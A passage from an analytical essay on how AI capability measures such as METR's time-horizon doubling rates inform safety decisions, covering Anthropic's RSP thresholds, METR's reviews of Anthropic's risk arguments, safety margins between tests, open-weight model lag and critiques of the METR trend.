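| Planning for a nearby target | level of the best models | mistaken human times |
| Planning for a distant target | rate | slower growth of compute, or errors that grow with time |
| Whether AI has doubled a company's pace | ratio of two rates | scores of the newest models, choice of baseline |
| Whether a model needs stronger safeguards, or may be released | upper limit on that model's ability | saturation |
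| How far open-weight models lag | gap between two models | errors specific to either model |

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under the third version of its policy, Anthropic commits to at least a set of protections called ASL-3 once a model reaches the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. These protections include classifiers that guard against misuse, access controls and stronger security. A doubling time can't show whether a particular model has reached those thresholds. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in a public safety plan.

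A decision about one model doesn't always require a precise score. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small, counted a missing answer as a no, and ignored the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

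An argument like this needs an upper limit on what the model can do. If automating a field of research takes far more than 66 hours of unaided work, the top of Opus 4.6's interval, then the interval is narrow enough for the argument, and whether the model ranks above GPT-5.2 doesn't matter. If the danger began at 40 hours, the same interval would not settle whether the model had reached it. When a model passes nearly every task, as Mythos Preview did on AISI's cyber suite, the tests provide hardly any upper limit, so the decision has to rest on other evidence.

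The rate still determines how wide a safety margin should be, because models improve between tests:

margin = 2^(months between tests / doubling time)

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that tests every six months should act once a model is within a factor of 3.2 of a threshold; if they double every seven months, the factor is 1.8. METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks, long enough for time horizons to grow by about 60% at the faster rate.

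Governments want to know how long they have before anyone can download an open-weight model as capable as today's best closed ones. AISI matches open models to closed ones, and the time between the two releases gives the lag without a doubling time. If the gap between two models' time horizons is wrong by a factor of 1.5, the match is off by 2.7 months at AISI's February rate, which is nearly half of a six-month lag.

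### Doubts about both numbers

METR's original paper defended the trend by arguing that even if time horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, AI would still do days or weeks of software work within a decade. The formula supports this, because a tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which delays the forecast by less than two years even at a doubling time of seven months.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, rejects this defence because the error may not be the same for every task. On a few problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired. If experts would save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, time horizons have grown more slowly than METR reports. Witkin does not measure that difference, and a tendency to time stronger people on harder tasks would have the opposite effect. Witkin also notes that no model in the original study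 passed more than 30% of attempts at the messier half of the tasks, which are closer to real work.

Lewis's objection that capability scales lack equal units applies especially to Anthropic's threshold. "Twice as fast" is meaningful only if a point on the index represents the same gain in capability before and after October 2025, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the answer depends on the scale. A rule that forbids releasing anything more capable than a named model would work however the scale was stretched, but it would still need tests that could tell the models apart.

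Even a correct score measures only performance on tests. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review it was unsurprising that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and that he called for much more work on such tests.

How quickly ability turns into real effects is a further question. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) looked for signs that organisations were using coding agents to build software they would otherwise have bought. In one survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one purchase for this reason. Yet purchased software had gained share in US investment. The paper calls its projections an extrapolation, not a forecast of what customers will do.

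A forecast of harm needs a similar link between what models can do and what happens. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) treats risk and the rate of progress separately. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, and also thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by then.
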